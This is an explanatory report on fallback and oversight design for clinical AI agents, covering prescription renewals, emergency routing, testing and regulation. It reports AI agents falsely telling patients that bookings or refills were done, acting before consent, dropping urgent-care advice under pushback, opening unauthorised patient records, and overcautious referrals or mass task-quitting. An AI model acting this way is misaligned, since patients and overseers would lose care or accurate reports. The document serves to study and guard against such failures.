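Suppose a patient asks an agent to renew tablets for high blood pressure. The agent has to find the prescription, ask about side effects, confirm the pharmacy, decide whether to renew, send the prescription and tell the patient. Partway through, it finds that a kidney test is overdue, so under the clinic's rules a doctor must now decide whether to renew.

| Design | What the agent does while it waits | Main weakness |
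|---|---|---|
| Suspend the whole task | Nothing, until a doctor approves the next step | The doctor opens a request with half the facts missing. |
| Drop to read-only work | Looks things up and summarises them | It can't prepare the kidney test, and it can still mislead the patient. |
| Finish the independent steps | Asks about side effects, confirms the pharmacy and drafts the test request | Somebody has to know which steps are truly independent. |

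*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a framework for governing agents that lets a restricted agent continue some read-only work. In its hospital example, an agent tries to open the records of patients whom its clinician doesn't treat. The system then restricts the agent, which can still summarise the charts it is allowed to see and consult medical guidelines but can't run new queries or alter data. The system also blocks the route the agent used until someone has investigated. For other problems, the framework's responses escalate from slowing the agent's use of a tool, to pausing or isolating the agent, to switching it off permanently.

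The hospital example shows that a "read-only" rule is too loose by itself, because the dangerous action was reading. Khan and colleagues therefore also block new queries. A read-only rule also doesn't limit what an agent says, which matters more when it talks to patients than when it writes summaries for clinicians. The framework sets demanding targets, such as stopping unauthorised access within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. It includes a plan to test agents on 50 to 100 scenarios but no results, so it offers design ideas without evidence that they work.

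Finishing the independent steps can save the patient a second wait. If the agent suspends everything, the doctor may open the request three hours later, find that nobody has asked about side effects, and have to wait until evening for the patient's answer. If the agent has already asked, the doctor can decide at once. A step is independent if it makes sense whichever way the doctor decides, such as confirming the pharmacy. Telling the patient to collect the tablets tomorrow isn't independent, because it assumes the doctor will approve them. An independent step must also pass the five-question test for low-risk actions.

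Whether the agent should keep working depends on what has gone wrong. An overdue kidney test is no reason to doubt the agent's ability to ask about side effects, so it can keep doing that. If the agent has just confused two patients, the rest of its work is suspect too, and the system should suspend the task, show the patient a fixed message and call a member of staff.

### Taking a history without giving advice

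Google researchers have tested guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), an agent that interviews patients but leaves all individual advice to a doctor. Their paper, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), defines individual advice as any diagnosis or any recommendation tailored to the patient, including tests, referrals and lifestyle changes as well as drugs. The agent may therefore ask when a headache started but may not tell the patient that it is a migraine.

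The agent interviews the patient in three phases. It takes a broad history, then asks targeted questions to choose between possible diagnoses, which it does not show the patient. Finally, it summarises the conversation so the patient can correct or add to it. A separate guardrail agent checks every reply for individual advice and can remove that advice. After the interview, the system writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor sees the note and message beside the full transcript, can edit them, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

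The transcript is an important safeguard because it lets the doctor check the note against what the patient wrote. The guardrail agent gives weaker protection than its separate role suggests, because the whole system is built on one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The guardrail agent and the agent it checks may both fail to recognise the same sentence as advice.

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in a randomised, blinded study in which actors played patients in 60 scenarios by text. They compared it with two groups under the same ban on advice: nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and primary care doctors with less than five years of independent practice. More experienced doctors then reviewed every case. g-AMIE did better than both groups at taking histories, summarising cases and proposing diagnoses and plans, and decisions on its cases were also better after the doctors' review. Reviewing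 g-AMIE's cases took doctors less time than full consultations had taken in earlier work.

The study put the human clinicians at a disadvantage. Doctors normally explain their thinking as they talk to a patient, but here they had to avoid doing so. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants beat the doctors on many measures, perhaps because they were more used to this kind of interview and had more years of practice. The researchers say the study probably underestimates clinicians. The study is good evidence that an agent can do useful work while one kind of decision waits, but weak evidence that it takes a better history than a doctor does in an ordinary clinic.

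The design also assumes that the decision can wait, since the doctor reviews the case after the interview ends. In one real output that the paper reproduces, the note didn't mention that the patient might need hospital care. A doctor may catch such an omission, but could catch it too late if the case sits in a queue for two hours. This kind of agent therefore needs a separate trigger for emergencies.

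### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing an agent that is meant to make some decisions without a doctor. The pilot, which the state announced in January 2026, uses a system from the startup Doctronic to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. According to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026), patients choose from drugs they have taken before and answer clinical questions. If the system finds a refill appropriate, it sends the prescription to their pharmacy.

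Utah's pilot lets an AI system renew prescriptions for 190 common medicines, excluding injections and drugs for pain and ADHD, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. The system may not start a new prescription or change a treatment plan, and it must refer uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which the system can renew drugs in that class by itself.

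State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah officials waived those rules and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended, saying it had learned of the agreement only after the launch. The state's AI office replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor reviewing every recommendation. Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) reported in July that the board still wanted the pilot halted.

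TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the state's published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious.

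Out of every 100 requests, the system renewed about 66 that doctors accepted and 6 or 7 that they would have held back for more information. It referred about 19 with good reason and 9 needlessly. It thus referred about three-quarters of the cases in which a doctor saw a reason to pause. If the same rates held after doctors stopped reviewing, 6 or 7 patients in every 100 would get a renewal that a doctor would have delayed. Many of them would come to no harm, since the test results that doctors ask for are often normal. But the 9 needless referrals take up only a doctor's time, so the state's AI office is right to call overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

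The 91% figure may also be too favourable, because doctors judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about dizziness, the doctor would not know if the patient was dizzy. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, raised a related worry in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. Patients who come for a renewal sometimes mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to work out whether the drug is causing it. The state could check whether the AI misses symptoms by having doctors phone a random sample of patients and take their own history before they look at the AI's.

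### A refill request that mentions chest pain

Suppose a 61-year-old patient asks an agent to renew metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, which they take for angina. The patient writes that the tablets ran out on Monday and that their chest has felt tight since breakfast.

An agent that treats this as an administrative request would repeat the mistake with the swollen leg. It could get the drug, dose and pharmacy right and still leave the patient at home with a heart attack. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi et al., 2026), Amazon's test of patient-facing agents, describes an imaginary agent that handles an appointment request better. It first asks how severe the problem is, notices a risk from the patient's medicines and arranges an urgent video visit.

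Stopping the conversation would leave the patient without a reply or tablets. Suddenly stopping metoprolol can worsen angina and even cause a heart attack, so the missed doses may be part of the emergency.

A restricted agent could handle the message like this:

1. A fixed rule recognises the chest tightness. The system puts the renewal on hold but keeps the request open.
2. The screen immediately shows a text that clinicians wrote in advance. It tells the patient to call the emergency number now and not to wait for a reply in the chat, and it includes a button that dials the number.
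3. The system calls a nurse. Its message quotes the patient's own words and adds that the patient has been without metoprolol since Monday.
4. The screen asks whether the patient has called for help. If the answer is no, or none comes within a minute, the system tells the nurse to phone the patient and calls a second person as well.
5. The nurse takes over, and a clinician later decides what to do about the metoprolol.

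If the patient writes two minutes later that the pain has gone and asks for the refill again, the system should pass the message to the nurse and keep the renewal on hold. Patients often play down symptoms, and angina can come and go. A fixed rule prevents the patient from persuading the agent to lift the hold. In PatientAgentBench, the weakest agents sometimes dropped a correct recommendation to seek urgent care because the patient objected.

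### Leaving the conversation or staying in it

Some designers would take the language model out of the conversation completely in an emergency. Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, describe Healink, which answers patients' questions after they have seen a doctor or left hospital. A router sorts each message before the model can answer. Messages about chest pain, severe bleeding, a severe allergic reaction or suicidal thoughts go straight to a clinician, and the model writes nothing. The triggers are fixed clinical signs that don't depend on how the model interprets the message. Guan and colleagues argue that no language model should mediate the response to an emergency that could kill the patient quickly.

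If a fixed rule handles emergency messages, the model never replies to them and so can't offer false reassurance. Engineers can also test the rule one phrase at a time. But the rule first has to recognise the emergency, and patients don't always use the expected words. A patient having a heart attack might write that "an elephant is sitting on me", or mention only a heavy left arm.

A missed message can also end the conversation. Another part of Healink closes it, with an explanation, if the patient describes symptoms that don't fit their known diagnosis. This check is meant to prevent answers about the wrong person or problem. But a patient recovering from an ear infection who reports a heavy arm could be cut off when they most need help. An unexpected symptom in a recently treated patient should be a reason to call someone.

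The published evaluations scored the quality of answers to 400 real follow-up questions and a separate set of 85, which doctors judged without knowing who had written each answer. These scores don't establish how well the router works, because it could miss an emergency even in a system that answers questions well.

Sending the patient to a clinician also helps only if a clinician is free. The doctors who wrote the comparison answers for the Healink study handled 40 to 60 follow-up questions per shift. If one of them takes ten minutes to reply, a patient whose message was queued without any acknowledgement may think nobody has seen it.

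The alternative is to give fixed emergency instructions, keep the conversation open and bring a nurse into it, as in the metoprolol example. Clinicians wrote the instructions beforehand, so this also keeps the language model out of the response. The patient gets instructions within seconds, and the nurse can see whether they are still replying. But a patient with chest pain may keep typing when they should be calling an ambulance, so the screen needs one clear instruction and very few questions.

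The argument for keeping the chat open is stronger when someone is thinking about suicide. The chat may be the only contact anyone has with them, and they may take a sudden end to it as a rejection. While a nurse or crisis worker is joining, the agent could use fixed messages to give the number of a crisis line, ask whether the person is in immediate danger and where they are, and tell them truthfully that someone is coming. The nurse or crisis worker can then respond to what the person has said.

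The case for removing the model is also strong here. The most common safety failure in PatientAgentBench was recognising suicidal thoughts but leaving out the number of the US 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. This accounted for almost all the rare outright safety failures among the best models. Vatanparvar and colleagues conclude that engineers should build crisis information in as a fixed behaviour instead of relying on the model to include it. It makes sense to accept a fixed message that may sound colder than a good model's reply for the few minutes before a person arrives, because an unsuitable reply could do lasting harm.

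A model that doesn't write the reply can still help detect emergencies. Suppose a service has 1,000 conversations a day, five of them real emergencies. A list of fixed phrases catches 80% of the emergencies and wrongly flags 3% of the other conversations, so it misses one emergency a day and makes about 30 needless calls. Now add a model that reads every message, catches 90% of emergencies and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations. If either can call a nurse and their errors are independent, together they miss one emergency every ten days and make about 49 needless calls a day. In practice their errors will overlap, because an ambiguous message is hard for both, so the gain will be smaller. As with the list of low-risk actions, the model may add calls but not cancel them.

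### Telling patients that something has happened

While patients wait for staff, they decide what to do next partly from what the agent tells them. If it says that a nurse has received the message, they may stop looking for help, so the statement has to be true. Some models make up such confirmations.

PatientAgentBench tested ten models in 1,200 simulated conversations each. Another language model played the patient, and the agents could use 15 software tools, for example to book appointments and request refills. Two models graded each conversation from 1 to 5 on six measures, with 3 as the pass mark. Pass rates ranged from 56% to 99% for clinical safety and from 58% to 98% for using the software accurately.

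The weakest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, often reported that it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when it had not used any tool. GPT-OSS-120B also scored poorly, but it rarely invented an action and usually offered the patient another way to get the task done. The strongest models didn't claim to have finished tasks they had never started, but they sometimes got the details wrong. Some agents repeatedly told patients that an appointment was on July 2 when the software had booked July 3. Weaker agents also tended to act before the patient had agreed, which led one simulated patient to ask, "Wait, did you actually send that?"

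The absolute pass rates may be too low. In a check on 75 conversations, the grading models scored clinical safety almost a point lower than clinicians did, though most of their scores were within one point of the clinicians'. The top of the ranking may also be biased, because the two graders, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were among the ten models tested and took the first two places. They didn't know which model they were grading, but they may still have favoured answers that resembled their own. Neither problem affects the finding about invented actions, which a reader can confirm by comparing the agent's claims with the log of tools it used.

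Ordinary software can make the same comparison during a conversation. It should show "Your appointment is booked" only after the booking system returns a confirmation, and it should copy the date from that confirmation rather than let the model retype it. In fallback, fixed software should write every status message. For the metoprolol request, the message might read: "Your refill has not been sent. A nurse has been called but has not yet replied." The second sentence should change only when the nurse acknowledges the call.

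Better instructions help as well. When Vatanparvar and colleagues built rules for clinical screening and safety into an agent without changing its model, its pass rates rose to nearly 99% on all six measures. They based those rules on the benchmark's results, so the agent may do worse on problems the benchmark doesn't contain.

Research prototypes have rarely included such protections. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of medical agents published between October 2023 and June 2025. Only six fully implemented a way for a person to approve or redirect the agent while it was working. Two had full error recovery, meaning the agent detected a failure, retried or switched methods, and could show that this worked.

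These numbers describe research papers, not the products hospitals buy. Many of the systems also had less need for a human checkpoint because they answered test questions or helped discover drugs. Only 11 of the 49 fully implemented any patient interaction or monitoring. Still, a hospital that adapts a published design will usually have to add checkpoints and recovery steps itself.

### Half-finished tasks

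One simple way to make an agent safer is to tell it that it may give up. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) with 12 models in 144 simulated scenarios, using tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and health records. The users' instructions were harmless but left out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

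Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The baseline didn't mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit, and the third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. The requirement raised it by 0.40, while the average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03.

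That small loss is an average across models with quite different results. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, while the six open models gained about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85. Claude 4 Sonnet more than doubled its safety score with almost no loss in helpfulness, but it did so by quitting 72% of the tasks, which staff would have to take over in a clinic.

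The safety score also doesn't measure harm caused by quitting. It measures only the risk of the actions the agent takes, so an agent that stops before doing anything gets a perfect score, even if someone urgently needed the task done. This is reasonable for the bitcoin transfer, because the money stays where it is, but a patient who needs a drug can get worse without it.

Under the full instructions, the agent should not quit if it has other actions that are definitely safe, or if it can safely gather more information. In the case of the overdue kidney test, an agent that followed this rule would hold the renewal and still ask about side effects. Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse tool and suggest that future agents learn to choose between asking for clarification, requesting permission and stopping.

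Even a justified decision to stop an agent can harm a patient if it comes partway through a task. Suppose a doctor has signed an order to switch a patient from rivaroxaban to apixaban, two drugs that prevent blood clots. The agent cancels the rivaroxaban, and a safety check trips before it enters the apixaban. If the agent stops there, the patient has no protection against a clot. Reversing the steps doesn't solve the problem, because stopping between them would leave both drugs on order, and a patient who takes both could bleed.

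Database engineers have a standard answer, called a transaction, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. A hospital's record system could treat the switch as one transaction. That isn't always possible when the steps involve separate systems, such as the hospital's record and an outside pharmacy. Designers then have to decide in advance whether the system should finish the task, undo it or hold it at each point where it might stop:

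| What tripped the check after the rivaroxaban was cancelled | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The link to the appointment system failed. | Finish | The doctor has signed the order, and it doesn't depend on appointments. |
| The record shows a serious reaction to apixaban. | Undo and call the doctor | The switch itself is now in doubt, and the patient was already taking rivaroxaban. |
| The agent may have opened the wrong patient's record. | Undo and call the doctor | This patient may never have needed the switch, and another patient may still be waiting for it. |
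| The pharmacy's system didn't confirm the apixaban order. | Hold and call a pharmacist | Sending the order again could supply the drug twice, and not sending it could leave the patient with none. |

If the model is under suspicion, ordinary software should finish or undo the switch by following the signed order, without using the model to interpret it. If the system has to pause and call staff, the call should begin with the unfinished step and the time of the next dose, such as "Apixaban order not confirmed, next dose due at 20:00".

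The agent can avoid many of these situations by doing its checks before it changes anything. It can look for allergies, confirm the patient's identity and test the connection to the pharmacy while the old prescription is still active. It should write to the patient last. If it has already told the patient to throw away the old tablets, restoring the order in the record won't bring them back, and someone has to reach the patient before the next dose.

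## Testing the design and meeting the rules

Designers can test the system in five stages, each closer to ordinary care than the last. They inject faults on a bench, run simulated patients, rehearse with staff, run the system silently alongside care, and then monitor it in live use. A hospital shouldn't wait for real faults to find out whether a fallback works, because they are rare and each one puts a patient at risk.

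### Bench tests and simulated patients

In bench tests, engineers cause each fault on purpose and record whether the system detects it, how long detection takes and what the system delivers in the meantime. For the norepinephrine pump, they would unplug the pressure cable, freeze the reading at 66 mmHg, make it drift upwards by 1 mmHg a minute, jam the pump and cut the network. The frozen and drifting readings need the most attention because a plausible wrong reading is harder to detect than a missing one. Engineers should also test harmless events, such as a nurse flushing the arterial line, for false triggers.

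The FDA recommends testing a closed-loop device under sensor noise and dropout, actuator failure, worst-case delivery rates, and clinical disturbances such as a change in another treatment. It also recommends running worst-case tests on the final finished device, since a prototype may behave differently.

Bench tests show whether a device meets its specification, so they can't reveal that the specification is wrong, as it was for Boston Scientific's Safety Mode.

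Simulated patients can reveal some of these mistakes. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated trial that checked whether an automated insulin controller was stable in 300 virtual patients. Each virtual patient had a different set of values for the 26 adjustable values in a 13-equation model of the body. A simulation can also give the same patient both treatments. Designers could cut the pressure signal at the same moment in two runs, stop the pump in one and hold its rate in the other, and compare the results.

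The simulation's results depend on how accurate the model is. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that published studies contain little information about which patient characteristics occur together. If designers choose each value separately, they may create impossible patients and miss combinations found in real ones. Simulating 30,000 patients instead of 300 reduces the effect of chance, but if none of them bleeds, the simulation can't show what a fixed rate does to a bleeding patient. Designers also need evidence that the model is accurate during fallback, because a model that predicts glucose well under automatic control may be wrong after an hour without adjustments.

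### Rehearsals and silent running

The FDA expects makers to verify their fallback modes and alarm systems. If a fallback needs a person to respond, makers should also verify that users can react in time to prevent a hazardous situation and carry out the expected tasks. A drill for the norepinephrine pump should therefore continue after the phone rings, until a nurse has set a safe rate.

Drills should take place in the rooms and on the shifts where staff will use the system, including at night. In some drills, the assigned nurse should be unavailable, and in others several pumps should call staff at the same time. Staff may respond faster than usual if they know it's a drill. The FDA warns that makers can't always predict user errors with automation until people use the device in realistic conditions.

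In silent running, the system receives live data but staff don't see or act on its output. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of software for Alzheimer's disease, recommends silent running before live use, partly to check how the software works with local systems and handles failures. NYU Langone Health runs new tools in the background for months, then sends live alerts to a small group of physicians who judge whether the alerts are accurate, timely and relevant, according to TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*.

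Silent running shows how often the trigger would fire on real patients. Past records may not show this, because they can contain laboratory results that weren't yet available when the system would have needed them. But silent running can't show how quickly staff respond, because nobody receives a call. It also can't fully test a closed-loop controller, because a nurse is still setting the dose and the patient's blood pressure reflects the nurse's decisions rather than the controller's.

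### Parts that work separately but fail together

Suppose a doctor confirms a new drug order at 13:59. The hospital's link to the pharmacy is down, so the software queues the order. At 14:00, a safety trigger blocks the ward assistant from sending anything new, and the system calls the doctor. The doctor sees that the pharmacy has no order and enters it by hand at 14:05. At 14:07 the link recovers, the software sends the queued order, and the patient has two orders for the same drug.

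Testers would find the danger only by running the whole sequence, because each part would pass its own test. The queue doesn't lose orders, the block stops new ones, and the pharmacy accepts a valid order entered by hand.

In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue that failures of AI agents often come from how planning, memory, tools and users interact. They also point out that an agent may take different steps each time it starts from the same situation, so one successful run proves little. If an unsafe sequence occurs in one run out of 50, testers need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

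Testers can write rules that must hold in every possible sequence of events, since there are too many sequences to write down the correct result for each. Even six events can happen in 720 sequences. For the duplicate order, the rule could be that once a person takes over, no earlier order takes effect unless that person releases it.

Mirto and colleagues classified 262 papers on testing agents and related systems. The main subject was the agent's behaviour in 105 papers and whether a system stays reliable over time in only 14. One reviewer screened the papers, and the counts don't measure the papers' quality. Mirto and colleagues' own medical case study is constructed, so it illustrates why whole-sequence tests are needed but can't show how many more faults they would find.

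### What to measure

Six measures cover the main ways a fallback can fail. The results below are invented. The first comes from 200 faults injected in bench tests, the next four from 50 live fallbacks with a ten-minute limit, and the last from one patient.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-trigger rate | Faults that caused no trigger ÷ all faults | 6 ÷ 200 = 3% |
| Share of triggers that were false | False triggers ÷ all triggers | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% |
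| Time to acknowledgement | Time of acknowledgement − time of trigger | Median 1 minute, 95th percentile 6 minutes |
| Time to takeover | Time a person takes control − time of trigger | Median 3 minutes, 95th percentile 9 minutes |
| Share that expired unanswered | Fallbacks that reached the limit before anyone took over ÷ all fallbacks | 2 ÷ 50 = 4% |
| Harm during the waiting period | Σ (harm rate × minutes at that rate) | 40 mmHg-minutes |

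The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of takeovers happened. Here the median is well below the limit, but the 95th percentile is only a minute below it. With 50 fallbacks, the 95th percentile depends on the two or three slowest responses, so it could change a lot the following month. Fallbacks that nobody answered must stay in the calculation, counted as longer than the limit. Leaving them out would make a ward that ignored some calls look faster than it was.

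A hospital can't calculate the missed-trigger rate from the system's own records, because the system doesn't record faults it fails to detect. The hospital has to inject faults or compare the records with an independent source, such as nurses' notes.

For the last measure, the hospital needs an observable substitute for harm. With norepinephrine, it could use how far blood pressure falls below 65 mmHg and for how long. A patient who spends four minutes at 60 and two at 55 has a shortfall of 5 × 4 + 10 × 2 = 40 mmHg-minutes. A cuff gives only a rough estimate of this shortfall, and the hospital needs a separate total for pressure that is too high.

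### Are 300 successful drills enough?

Suppose a hospital will connect patients only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of fallback calls fail. Before testing, it defines a failure as a drill in which nobody sets a safe rate within ten minutes. Staff then complete 300 drills without a failure.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the drills are independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

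p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

The system just passes. If *n* drills produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 drills without a failure.

One failure in 300 drills would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%. The hospital could instead plan 473 drills and allow one failure, but it must choose this plan before starting. If it keeps adding drills until the result is good enough, the calculation is no longer valid. Even a good system can fail the test by chance. A system that fails once in 200 calls would complete 300 drills without a failure only 22% of the time.

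Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the system calls staff. The unit described earlier, with 12 pumps and about 17 false triggers a day, could have a failed call every six days. If each trigger required two positive checks with independent errors, the unit would have about 13 calls a month, and one would fail every seven to eight months.

The drills must also be independent. If 30 nurses do ten each, and a nurse who succeeds once always succeeds, the 300 drills count as only 30 independent tests and the upper bound is 9.5%. If every drill happens on a weekday afternoon, the result doesn't apply to nights. The hospital should repeat the drills after any change to the software or staffing that could affect the response.

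### What the log should contain

The FDA recommends that closed-loop devices log mode changes, clinicians' interventions, system variables, adjustments and everything users enter. The logs should be detailed enough for investigators to find the root cause if the system fails or a patient is harmed.

The log of a fallback should include the readings before the trigger, the reason it fired, the treatment delivered during the wait, and each call, acknowledgement and takeover. For a language-model agent, it should also include the model's version, every tool it used and the exact words the patient saw. All the clocks have to agree. If the pump's clock runs two minutes ahead of the phone system's, a nurse who answers after one minute will appear to have answered before the trigger.

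### Monitoring after launch

A system can get worse after passing every test. The University of Pennsylvania Health System used an algorithm to predict which cancer patients were likely to die, so that doctors would discuss their wishes with them. A routine check found that it had become seven percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money*. The study's lead author said the algorithm had failed hundreds of times to prompt a discussion. Nothing alerts staff to a missed prompt, so they had little chance of noticing the decline from day to day.

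Such checks seem to be uncommon. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, says that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch.

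The review is better evidence of a gap in reporting than of how many hospitals have stopped overseeing their systems, because a hospital may oversee a system without describing this in a published study. It therefore doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". Yesil's article also doesn't give the review's title or authors, so readers can't check how the studies were chosen or what counted as formal oversight. Even if the 12 were a random sample and their reports were complete, up to 22% of deployments could have such oversight, by the same calculation as for the drills.

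Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found no validated methods or agreed metrics for monitoring AI systems in live use. A hospital can still name someone to review the six measures every month and give that person authority to restrict the system. It should also keep running drills, because a unit with one real fault a month would otherwise take years to notice that its response had become less reliable.

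### The European Union's AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system that the AI Act classes as high-risk must be able to override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. The system must then be able "to come to a halt in a safe state".

Article 14 doesn't define a safe state. It can reasonably be read as requiring the AI to stop but not the treatment, so a norepinephrine pump could switch to a fixed rate when a nurse presses the stop button.

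A separate provision requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The European Commission's *Article 15* says that the technical solutions "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is one permitted way to achieve robustness but is not itself required. Recital 75, an explanatory passage that DATUREX reproduces, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it detects certain anomalies or leaves set boundaries.

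Neither article applies yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include risk assessment for health insurance. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* explains that these products include medical devices that need an outside body's assessment.

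Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market when the rules start must meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A pump model launched in 2027 could therefore be used for years without having to meet Articles 14 and 15. Its maker must still comply with the EU's existing medical device law, which requires monitoring after sale.

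Some details are also missing. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify which of the AI Act's requirements need not apply because medical device law already gives equal or better protection. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards that makers can use to show compliance with the high-risk rules, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). It covers quality management, and the rest were still in development.

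From the same dates, hospitals that use high-risk systems will have to assign oversight to competent people and keep automatic logs for at least six months, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). Six months is short for studying rare events, because a unit with one real fault a month would have only about six to examine.

### The FDA's position on urgent decisions

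In the United States, the first question is whether the software counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January 29, lists four criteria that decision-support software must meet to avoid being classed as one. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a health professional's decision, and must let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

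*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that the FDA no longer treats support for time-critical decisions as a failure of the third criterion, but still considers urgency under the fourth. People rely more on automated suggestions when they have no time to consider other information.

According to Faruq and Deoras, who work at the FDA, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from certain routine data. The FDA still oversees the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It also oversees software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis or stroke and alerts a clinician.

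Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach hasn't changed and that the agency still hasn't said when a decision becomes time-critical. A message that recommends a new norepinephrine rate within ten minutes would almost certainly count as time-critical. That doesn't forbid the message, but its maker should expect to meet the FDA's device requirements.

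The guidance covers only software for health professionals, so an agent that advises patients can't use this exemption. The FDA has also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments by October 19, 2026, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*. A discussion paper creates no obligations, and the FDA's closed-loop guidance makes no specific recommendations for machine learning.

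FDA clearance also doesn't show that a fallback will work on a particular ward. Under the most common route, a maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. TechTarget reports that researchers examined 1,357 AI devices cleared by December 5, 2025 and found that only three had been evaluated for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A hospital that buys a cleared device still needs to run its own drills.
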